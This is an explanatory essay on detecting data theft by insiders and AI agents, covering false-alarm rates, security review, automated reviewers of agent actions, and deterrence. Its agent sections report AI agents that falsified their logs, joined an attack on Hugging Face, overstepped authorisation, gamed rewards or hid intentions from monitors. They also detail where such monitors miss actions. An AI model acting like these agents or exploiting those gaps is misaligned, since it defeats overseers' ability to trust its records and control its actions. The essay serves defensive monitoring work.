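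In MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), participants reported 76 ways of avoiding suspicion and 24 ways of getting data out. Many of these broke no rule. The logs captured many of the exfiltration methods, but these looked much like normal work. MITRE concluded that detecting exfiltration on its own was unlikely to be worthwhile, and advised companies to concentrate on the riskier activity that comes before it. People with malicious intentions searched for and collected information differently from colleagues doing the same task honestly, both in the office and at home. Most of the useful signs came from software on the employee's computer, not from network traffic.

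MITRE also tested whether the order of someone's actions gave them away. It generated 5,957,005 sequences of activities and found only 13 that were potentially useful. With so many candidates and so few people, some of those 13 may have separated the two groups by luck. MITRE recommends looking for risky activities that occur together, in any order.

Working outside normal hours is another popular signal that MITRE advises against using, except in extreme cases. The insider at the technology company opened files at unusual times on every day that Agrafiotis and colleagues list. But many honest people at a multinational do the same, and at C the researchers couldn't tell which time zone some of the logs used.

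MITRE found that anomaly detection was "not helpful" for detecting insider risk. The experiment's design may partly explain this. Honest and dishonest participants had all left their usual work to collect and send sensitive documents, so both groups would have looked abnormal, though they differed in how they did the task. Still, honest employees do get unusual assignments, and a tool that can't distinguish these from theft will produce many false alarms.

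MITRE's public summaries give no detection or false-alarm rates, and it offers its detailed lists only to people who run insider-risk programmes. The participants also knew that nobody would prosecute them. According to *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, updated in 2026, MITRE is still working out which signs in the logs best indicate malicious exfiltration.

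### People who are leaving

A company can improve its odds of spotting theft by watching fewer people. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) examined thefts in CERT's database of insider crimes and estimated that about 70 per cent of thieves who left their jobs committed their last theft within 60 days of leaving. A company with 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 leave each year, would have about 164 people in that 60-day period at any time. Reviewing their activity closely is much more practical than reviewing everybody's.

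The 70 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Of 93 thefts, only 26 had precise enough dates and the right order of events. The researchers fitted a curve to these 26, in which the likelihood that the last theft fell on a given day dropped by about 2 per cent with each day further back from the departure. A statistical test rejected the fit, but they used the curve anyway because they had so few cases. They also counted only thefts that employers discovered after the thief had left, which leaves out thieves who stayed.

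The abstract says that about 70 per cent of thieves "can be caught" this way, which overstates the finding. The study estimates how often a theft falls within the period, not how often a reviewer would recognise it, and Moore and colleagues knew of no company that had tried the method. The general pattern is still plausible, because it fits Linwei Ding's last uploads at Google and Intel's allegations against Luo. It doesn't fit Ding's earlier uploads or the case of Zheng, who was still working at GE when the company recorded him.

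### Files nobody should touch

A decoy is a file, password or other item that a company plants because nobody has a reason to use it. The normal number of uses is zero, so the company doesn't need to know what normal behaviour looks like.

Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, used a decoy against a suspected spy. According to the lawsuit it filed in March 2025, Rippling created a channel called "d-defectors" on Slack, its internal messaging service, and sent senior people at its competitor Deel a letter mentioning the supposedly embarrassing channel. Within hours, an employee in Ireland searched for it. The search was strong evidence because employees had no reason to look for the channel, which suggested that someone who had seen the letter had told him the name. He later admitted in a sworn statement that he had been spying for Deel, which denies wrongdoing. Because Rippling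 already suspected him, the case shows that a decoy can confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't show how often one would catch an unknown thief.

Decoys produce false positives. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file they can reach, and a curious employee may click on "Salaries 2026" without planning to steal anything. An attempt to log in with a decoy password is better evidence, because the person has to find the password and then try to use it. A thief who takes only the files needed for their job may never touch a decoy, so an untouched decoy is weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

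### Agents as users

An agent's operator can record every tool call and so avoid many of the problems Erola and colleagues had with missing logs. The operator has to keep the record where the agent can't alter it, because some of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident falsified theirs. The agent also needs its own account. If it works through an employee's account, the software will combine their activity in one profile, and an agent that reads hundreds of files in a few minutes will make almost anything the employee does look normal.

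The biggest advantage is that a company can run an agent on the same task again and again. MITRE needed 150 people to compare honest and dishonest versions of one task, but a company could run an agent 999 times on a copy of its data and count the confidential files it opened each time. If it flags the next run only when that run opens more files than all 999 others, an innocent run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alert. In general, with $n$ comparison runs, the false-positive rate is at most

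$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is true even if the agent's behaviour comes in bursts, so it avoids the problem with standard deviations. But it holds only if the new run uses the same agent, task and kind of data as the comparison runs. The method therefore suits an agent that answers delivery questions all day. A general assistant may summarise a contract in the morning and reorganise a file store in the afternoon, and no set of comparison runs will cover everything people ask it to do. The company also has to collect new comparison runs whenever it changes the model or adds a tool.

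Anomaly detection finds only unusual behaviour, so it can miss leaks from an agent that leaks routinely. The worst agent that Guo and colleagues tested overshared in almost all of the tasks designed to tempt it. A profile built from that agent's logs would treat oversharing as normal and might flag the rare run in which the agent didn't overshare. A company therefore has to check what an agent disclosed in past runs before using them as a baseline.

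Comparing an agent with its peers can fail because the peers may misbehave in the same way. Employees in the same role have different habits and loyalties, so one thief among 50 accountants may stand out, but 50 copies of a model may all misread the same instruction or follow the same planted text. More than half of the OpenAI agents that used the July message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a comparison among those agents would have shown attacking as typical. Comparing the group with its own past could have worked better, since the agents had become active enough to overload the package service.

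Several signals that work on people have no clear equivalent in agents. Agents don't resign, and they can work at any hour. "Grab and go" is also a poor sign of bad intentions, because an agent can read 50 documents to answer an innocent question, and an agent that steals data can take a summary instead of the files. Failure at a task might be a better warning sign, since blocked tasks seem to have led to much of what the OpenAI agents did. A company could watch an agent more closely after repeated failures or blocked requests, much as it would watch an employee who has resigned. This evidence comes from one company's test agents, so other companies should test the idea before relying on it.

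Decoys need some adjustment for AI agents. An agent that searches a whole folder will open any decoy file in it, so this is weak evidence of a problem. Using a decoy password that nobody gave it is more serious, although an overeager agent might do that to finish its work. A company can measure this by planting the password, running the agent on ordinary tasks and counting how often the agent tries to log in with it.

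MITRE's advice to watch what people search for and collect probably carries over best to AI agents. An agent usually has a written task, so a monitor can check whether the task required the files it opened, without a profile of past behaviour. SHADE-Arena, a 2025 benchmark, tested monitors that work roughly this way. Agents had to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one, while a language model read the record and rated how suspicious it was. The best monitor had an AUC of 0.87, within the range of DARPA's combined detectors, though the two tests are too different to compare closely. The models used as agents and monitors are now old. The method should work better on a hijacked agent that opens payroll files during a calendar request than on one that leaks information it had good reason to read.

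## False alarms and the people who review them

Leaks are a small fraction of what employees and agents do with data, so most alerts are false even when the monitor is accurate. Security teams have spent decades sorting the real alerts from the false ones by hand. Companies that run agents now give much of this work to AI models, which also make mistakes.

### How many alerts are real

Three numbers determine the share of alerts that are real. The base rate, $b$, is the share of all monitored events that are leaks. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of leaks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless events that it flags. Among $N$ events there are $Nb$ leaks, which produce $dNb$ true alerts, and $N(1-b)$ harmless events, which produce $fN(1-b)$ false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts makes $N$ cancel out:

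$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In 1999 Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist in Sweden, applied Bayes' theorem to software that detects network intrusions. He concluded that false alarms limit such software more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and ten of them leak data. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the leaks and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless calls. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 84 hours, a full day's work for eleven people.

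A monitor that caught all ten leaks would hardly change this, because the share of real alerts would rise only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the false alerts would have to fall to nine a day:

$$f = \frac{d\,b}{1-b} \approx 9 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is nine harmless calls in a million, about 110 times fewer than before.

The company could also raise the base rate by reviewing whole tasks. If the million calls belong to 20,000 tasks, and each leak is in a different task, one task in 2,000 contains a leak, compared with one call in 100,000. This helps only if the monitor judges each task as a whole. If it still judges single calls, and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 50 calls has about a 5 per cent chance ($1-0.999^{50}$) of containing a false alert. The company would then have about 975 harmless tasks to review instead of 1,000 harmless calls.

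### What analysts mean by a false positive

Most people who review alerts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99 per cent of the alarms were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them".

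The 99 per cent figure is one person's estimate, and it depends on what counts as false. Some analysts used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it. They used "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly matched its rule but came from legitimate activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that has chosen to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99 per cent.

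In DLP, an order number mistaken for a card number because it passes the Luhn test is a false alarm, and the payroll clerk's monthly email to the accountant is a benign trigger. A better pattern can prevent the false alarm but not the benign trigger, because the email does contain payroll data. To avoid flagging it, the monitor has to take into account that the accountant is allowed to receive that data. Agents will produce many benign triggers if they routinely send real customer data to couriers and suppliers who need it.

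Analysts also lack information that others in the company have. At one centre, they investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, although the networking team sat next to them. A company that keeps connecting its agents to new services can expect false alarms like this often.

Reviewers face competing pressures. At centres that monitor other companies' networks, analysts tended to escalate too many alarms because they feared missing a real one. Some centres judge staff by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick decisions.

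Studies disagree on how much false positives matter. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff didn't consider them a significant problem. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced them, and two disagreed. Both findings could be right if the staff in the earlier study didn't count benign triggers as false positives.

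Figures specific to DLP alerts are scarce. Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell (2025) report in *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise* that security teams often lack the time to review their DLP alerts or the context to resolve them quickly. Their employer, the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group, keeps the detailed results for clients, and its public summary names no sponsor. The claim is plausible, but a buyer can't use it to calculate anything.

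Fathollahi Kalkhoran's scan of a company server is more useful, although it covers only one company. About 35 per cent of its original flags were right, far more than one in 100, but the thesis's rough estimates imply that about 5 per cent of the files on that server were sensitive. That base rate is thousands of times higher than the one in the tool-call example. A correct flag also meant only that a file was sensitive, not that anyone was leaking it.

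### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides counts where the analysts in the interviews could only give estimates. The researchers studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users. They sorted alerts by cause with help from two of the center's analysts.

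| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Failed attack | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

These shares seem to cover only the roughly 14 million alerts since December 2020, because the study's 7.06 million benign triggers are 48.91 per cent of that number. More than a third of the benign triggers came from penetration tests, in which outsiders probe a network to find its weaknesses.

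The centre also had reports on 227 successful attacks going back to 2002, but only 11 of them happened in the years that the alerts cover. Four of those 11 set off no alerts, so a monitor can raise many alerts and still miss attacks.

The 0.01 per cent figure also overstates how easy the attacks were to find. Logs survive for five of the seven attacks that set off alerts. They contain 1,154 alerts related to those attacks, of which 1,101 came from a single compromised database. Someone who used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency set off only one alert, among 24,921 in total.

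Yang and colleagues found a promising way to narrow the search. They scored each kind of alert by its rarity and added up the scores for each machine each day. The three real attacks they checked all stood out. But the researchers already knew where to look, as they did with the insider who set off all twelve of CITD's measures.

The centre's records also suggest that five minutes is a reasonable estimate only for false alarms. At least two analysts worked on 70 of the 107 attacks for which the reports list who was involved, and the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. Staff tended to discover attacks during working hours, whatever time the attacks began, so a leak by an agent running overnight could go unnoticed until morning.

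### How well people judge alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a security operations centre in German-speaking Europe six real cases from that centre. Using their usual tools, the analysts had 30 minutes, or about five minutes a case, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

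They got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83 per cent. But four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67 per cent. On the two real cases, they got 19 of the 24 decisions right.

Analysts adequately explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm set off by ordinary developer traffic, but just one of them could explain the cause. Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's equipment database.

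The weak explanations matter even when the analyst guesses correctly. An analyst who can't explain why an alert is harmless can't write a rule to prevent the next false alarm, and a later reviewer can't check the decision.

The same results give a rough idea of what a first review would achieve in the example. Suppose reviewers recognise 79 per cent of real alerts, as in the two real cases, and wrongly escalate about 10 per cent of false ones, as they did in five of 48 decisions on false alarms. They would then pass on about 7 of the 9 true alerts and 100 of the 1,000 false ones. A senior analyst would have far fewer false alerts to check, but the company would catch only about seven leaks in ten, down from the nine that the monitor detects.

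Training reviewers to follow a set procedure may make them more accurate. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) divided ten junior analysts into two groups and had them judge 200 alerts. One group followed a four-stage process that included checking for related alerts and for evidence that an attack had succeeded. Its members were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert accurately. The result may overstate the benefit of the process, because a more senior analyst who helped design it apparently also set the correct answers.

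### Target, 2013

In 2013 hackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target. Months earlier, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system made by FireEye. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, the system detected the hackers' malware and raised an alarm. Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

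The detection Target had paid for had worked, but a March 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee found that the company had apparently also failed to respond to warnings about the routes the hackers planned to use to send the data out.

Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may not have trusted the alarm, and add that most centres avoid automatic blocking because a false alarm could interrupt the business. Whether it was careless to ignore this alarm depends on how many similar ones reached Minneapolis that week. Somebody should have read them all if there were ten, but the staff had little chance of picking out the right one if there were thousands.

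Investigating an alert doesn't guarantee the right response either, as OpenAI's staff showed with the agents' message board.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents have turned many ordinary users into alert reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue. (Some users avoid the requests altogether by switching them off.)

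The 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. To test whether users are paying attention, somebody has to plant a request they should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

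The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, so the true figure for ordinary users may be higher. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic reviewer does better. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A company could therefore ask a person once per task to approve where an agent may send data, instead of asking about each message.

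### What automatic reviewers miss

Anthropic began to replace these requests with an AI reviewer, which it calls auto mode, and made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the first version worked:

1. Actions that seem safe, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review.
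2. For everything else, a Claude model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it at length. Only a second objection blocks the action.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which might contain planted instructions. Removing them is a sensible protection against prompt injection, but it makes leaks harder to detect. If an agent emails a summary of the Harlow Foods memo, the reviewer can read the summary but not the memo, so it has no direct way to tell that the memo was confidential.

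Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful had gone beyond what its user had authorised. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later helped Anthropic strengthen the reviewer by writing synthetic attacks for it to catch. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to clean up code branches without saying which ones.

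OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases and on requests that users had approved (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
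|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick answer only, overeager actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both answers, overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, both answers, synthetic exfiltration | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026, commands shown to testers | 11% | not reported |
| Anthropic, August 2026, Apollo's attacks | 7% (12% before changes) | not reported |
| Anthropic, outside test, ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |
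| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | about 0.9% of requests |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | about 0.9% of requests |

The first two rows show that the second answer cut false positives by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17 per cent let through is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could well be 10 or 30 per cent. It is still Anthropic's most relevant figure for leaks by well-meaning agents, because the actions were real.

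Auto mode appears to have done very badly in the outside test, though the test's designers chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree, and another Claude model did much of the marking. The test also showed a weakness unrelated to judgement, which is that step 1 let dangerous actions through without sending them to the reviewing model. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached that model, which missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones it saw. Together with the overall totals, this implies that the model never checked about 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that were missed.

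Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is good news for users, but it is a weak test of the reviewer, because the attacks succeeded against those models only 0.09 per cent of the time without one. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts.

In their tests, both companies' reviewers did worse on overeager actions than on deliberate attacks. That is a concern for leak monitoring, because an agent that sends too much to the wrong client has usually misunderstood its instructions.

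### When the reviewer and the agent make the same mistake

Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of leaks will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they miss the same leaks, the second reviewer catches nothing extra. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the agent and its reviewer are versions of the same model, because both may classify the same leak as a reasonable action.

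Anthropic's early results fit this worry. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent had presumably made the same mistake, or it wouldn't have tried the action. But such cases may be hard for anyone to judge. OpenAI's reviewer also had more trouble with overeager actions, though researchers had invented those examples and no agent had necessarily misjudged them first.

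People may not catch the dangerous commands that an automated check misses. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent (six commands) of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

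A company could measure the overlap by collecting leaks its agent caused in tests and giving them to several reviewers, including models from other developers. It should also keep simpler checks, such as a search for registered account numbers. That search will miss many leaks, but it only matches numbers, so it can't repeat the agent's mistake about what the user agreed to.

### What still reaches a person

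Automatic review greatly reduces the number of interruptions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At that rate, a million actions would produce 300 questions for people, instead of the 72,000 they would get without automatic review.

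Most of the reduction in review time comes from sending refusals back to the agent instead of to a person. Anthropic's early version blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless calls. At that rate, a million harmless calls would produce 4,000 false positives, which would take people 333 hours to review at five minutes each. But the agent usually just tries again after a false positive, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI also stops an agent after repeated refusals.

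This works less well as a way to find out about leaks. A refusal may be enough if the agent has misunderstood its instructions, but if an outsider has hijacked it, the attacker can try again, and the security team may never hear about the first attempt. A company would do better to also report any attempt to send confidential data outside the company to a person, even when the reviewer has blocked it.

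Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model might make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long session as a whole. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, but gives no error rates.

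AI models can also go through records after an incident, although this isn't cheap. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in and the contents of the message board, at a cost of roughly $400,000. In its own report, METR calls the AI agents that did this work "often unreliable".

Monitoring AI agents also produces false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. But they also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 60 per cent of their alerts were false. That share would be higher where misbehaviour was rarer.

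One answer is to add more layers of automatic review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four that come before human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If the company in the example added two layers, each of which discarded 90 per cent of the false alerts and 10 per cent of the real ones, about ten false alerts and seven real ones would remain, provided the layers' mistakes were unrelated.

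The company also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews an alert. At Target, the malware kept running. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is safer, but every false positive then either takes up staff time or stops a harmless process. With the original 1,009 alerts a day, a company with this rule would need four people on duty day and night. With only one on duty, about 700 processes a day would stop because nobody had reviewed them in time, and nearly all of them would be harmless. With the 17 alerts left after two more layers, the reviews would take about an hour and a half a day, though somebody would still have to be on call at night.

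## Deterrence, exceptions and workarounds

False alarms tire reviewers and also lead companies to weaken their rules. When a DLP rule blocks the payroll clerk's email for the third month running, someone senior complains, and the quickest fix is to change the rule so that it logs the email instead of blocking it. A company can make dozens of such changes over a few years, each sensible on its own, and end up with software that stops very little.

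### How a DLP programme weakens

Companies often start a new rule in log-only mode to count the false positives first. This is good practice for a few weeks. But blocking brings complaints immediately and its benefit is uncertain, so it is easy to postpone the switch to blocking. Target's security staff made a similar choice when they turned off automatic deletion of malware.

Independent counts of how many companies never make the switch are hard to find. The closest figures come from a November 2026 survey of 400 security decision-makers, commissioned by the security vendor BlackFog, and cover only AI tools. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 32 per cent could detect employees using unapproved AI tools but couldn't consistently stop them, and that 35 per cent had a written policy on what employees may not type into a prompt but no technical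 means of enforcing it.

Exceptions are even harder to count, because companies rarely publish them. An urgent project gets a temporary exemption that nobody remembers to end, and an executive who travels a lot gets a permanent one. BlackFog (2026) says that pressure for productivity is pushing senior leaders to bypass AI safeguards. The company sells safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but there are older cases. In 2000 the CIA's inspector general reported that John Deutch, a former director of the agency, had kept highly classified material on unclassified home computers connected to the internet. Security staff had found the material in December 1996, and the agency took more than a year to report the matter to the Justice Department.

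Some systems never come under the rules. In the BlackFog survey, 56 per cent of respondents said that AI agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. DTEX (2026), another vendor, says that agents employees install themselves skip the review that a normal purchase would get. The rules also miss data that nobody has classified. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 3,120 security and IT professionals in which only 39 per cent of companies could fully classify their data.

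Often nobody is responsible for fixing these problems. The congressional report on Equifax blamed unclear lines of authority over its IT, and found that the company had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including one whose expiry disabled its traffic inspection.

These gaps multiply. Suppose a company's rules would catch 80 per cent of leaks if they all blocked and covered everyone. The software runs on 90 per cent of computers, 5 per cent of users have exemptions, and only half the rules block. If leaks are spread evenly, the software stops

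$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$$

or about a third of them. The true figure could well be lower, since the people with exemptions tend to handle the most sensitive files.

### Why honest employees evade controls

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort a rule required against the good they thought it did. The paper compares their willingness to make this effort to a budget. Each forced password change or blocked email uses up some of it, and once it runs out, employees start looking for ways around later rules. If this is right, a reasonable DLP rule can fail because of the irritating rules that came before it. Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is or how quickly it runs out.

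*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger study based on 118 interviews at a multinational company, found that many employees who broke the rules still cared about security. When employees felt they couldn't follow the official policy and do their work, they often invented their own precautions, which the researchers call shadow security. For example, a team might share a password because an official request for access takes too long, but be careful about who gets it. Security managers usually didn't know about these arrangements. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from them instead of eliminating them, because they show which official rules don't fit the work.

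Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues interviewed staff at five hospitals, followed nurses at two of them and analysed records of overridden alerts. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, dead batteries and chewed wristbands. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded. Some had stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes or carts and scanned those instead.

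For anyone who relies on logs, the copied barcodes are more worrying than the overrides, which leave a trace. Scanning a barcode on a doorframe produces the same record as scanning the patient. A later study by Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) describes staff putting polystyrene cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away from a computer. The logs would not have shown that workaround either.

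Similarly, an employee whose email to a client is blocked by DLP because of a large file may send the file from a personal account, where the company's software can't inspect it. The log then contains only the blocked email, so the rule appears to have worked. When a rule repeatedly blocks honest work, the company would do better to recognize that employees need another way to do it and provide one it can monitor.

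### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The agency set up a task force to find out how it had lost them. Senator Ron Wyden released parts of the task force's October 2017 report in 2020.

The report says a CIA employee took the data in the spring of 2016 from a unit that built hacking tools. It calls the unit's everyday security "woefully lax". Employees shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective limits on removable media, and users could access old data indefinitely. The system also lacked user activity monitoring, despite the national insider-threat policy of 2012.

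None of these precautions needed new technology. According to the task force, parts of the agency had for years run their own systems outside the control of its central IT department, because they wanted speed and their missions needed special functions. These exceptions presumably lasted because they had a valid purpose. The systems' owners could decide how far to police themselves, and no single official had the power to make sure every system was secure and stayed that way.

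The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later, and the task force warned that the agency might never have found out if the thief had given the data to a foreign state. The task force estimated that he stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that suggests how little the logs recorded. A jury convicted the employee, Joshua Schulte, in 2022, and he later received 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

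### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed warning signs. Teixeira, who did IT work for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service, until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general's report, released that December, found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the posts. But some members of the unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had looked for intelligence he didn't need.

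In September 2022 a colleague saw him writing on a note after viewing intelligence, but nobody established what he had written. In October his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into such material, and in January somebody saw him viewing it again. Most people in the unit knew only part of this. The inspector general found that a few knew more and deliberately didn't report all of it, because they feared that security officials would overreact. If any of them had reported it, the leak would probably have ended several months earlier.

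The unit had encouraged IT staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work, which made snooping harder to distinguish from interest. People on the night shift could also print large numbers of classified documents unmonitored. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira received a 15-year sentence in 2024.

The colleagues were reluctant to report, much as people were reluctant to let DLP software block data transfers. In both cases they expected a clumsy response, so they chose a weaker one. People might be more willing to speak up if the first step were smaller, such as restricting access for a week while someone checks.

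### Whether monitoring deters employees

Most research on deterrence asks people what they would do, which is weak evidence of what they actually do. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies about hypothetical cases of misuse. People who knew that their employer monitored computers expected punishment to be more likely or more severe. Expected severity reduced their stated intention to break the rules more than expected likelihood did.

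Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied actual behaviour at 392 restaurants belonging to five companies. At different times, the restaurants installed software that flagged probable theft by waiters, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 per cent, mainly because waiters changed their behaviour and less because dishonest staff left. Waiters may also have moved to kinds of theft the software couldn't identify, so total theft may have fallen less.

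A trial at a large academic hospital is much closer to DLP. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without permission. About half received an email warning that night. Only 2 per cent of them did so again, compared with 40 per cent of those who got no warning. That is a very large effect for one email. (Culbertson ran a company that sells such software.) But much of this behaviour is probably curiosity about a neighbour or a relative, and curious people have little reason to continue once they know somebody has noticed. Someone who already has a buyer for the data might just become more careful after a warning.

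Monitoring can also backfire. *Stripped of Agency*, by Thiel and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task than people who didn't. The researchers think monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own conduct.

The evidence on on-screen warnings shown before an action comes mostly from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million of them. Users ignored only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. People therefore heed some warnings, and the design and the number of false alarms probably both matter. A DLP warning that the user can override may stop many accidents if it is rare and specific, but it will not stop anyone who already knows the file is confidential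 and has decided to take it.

### What replaces punishment for an agent

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that agents already fit the official definitions of an insider threat because those definitions depend on access, not intent. But deterrence does depend on intent. The prospect of losing a salary, a career or their freedom can deter employees from stealing a file, but an agent has none of these to lose. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* says that an agent weighs progress towards its objective instead of the consequences a human insider would consider.

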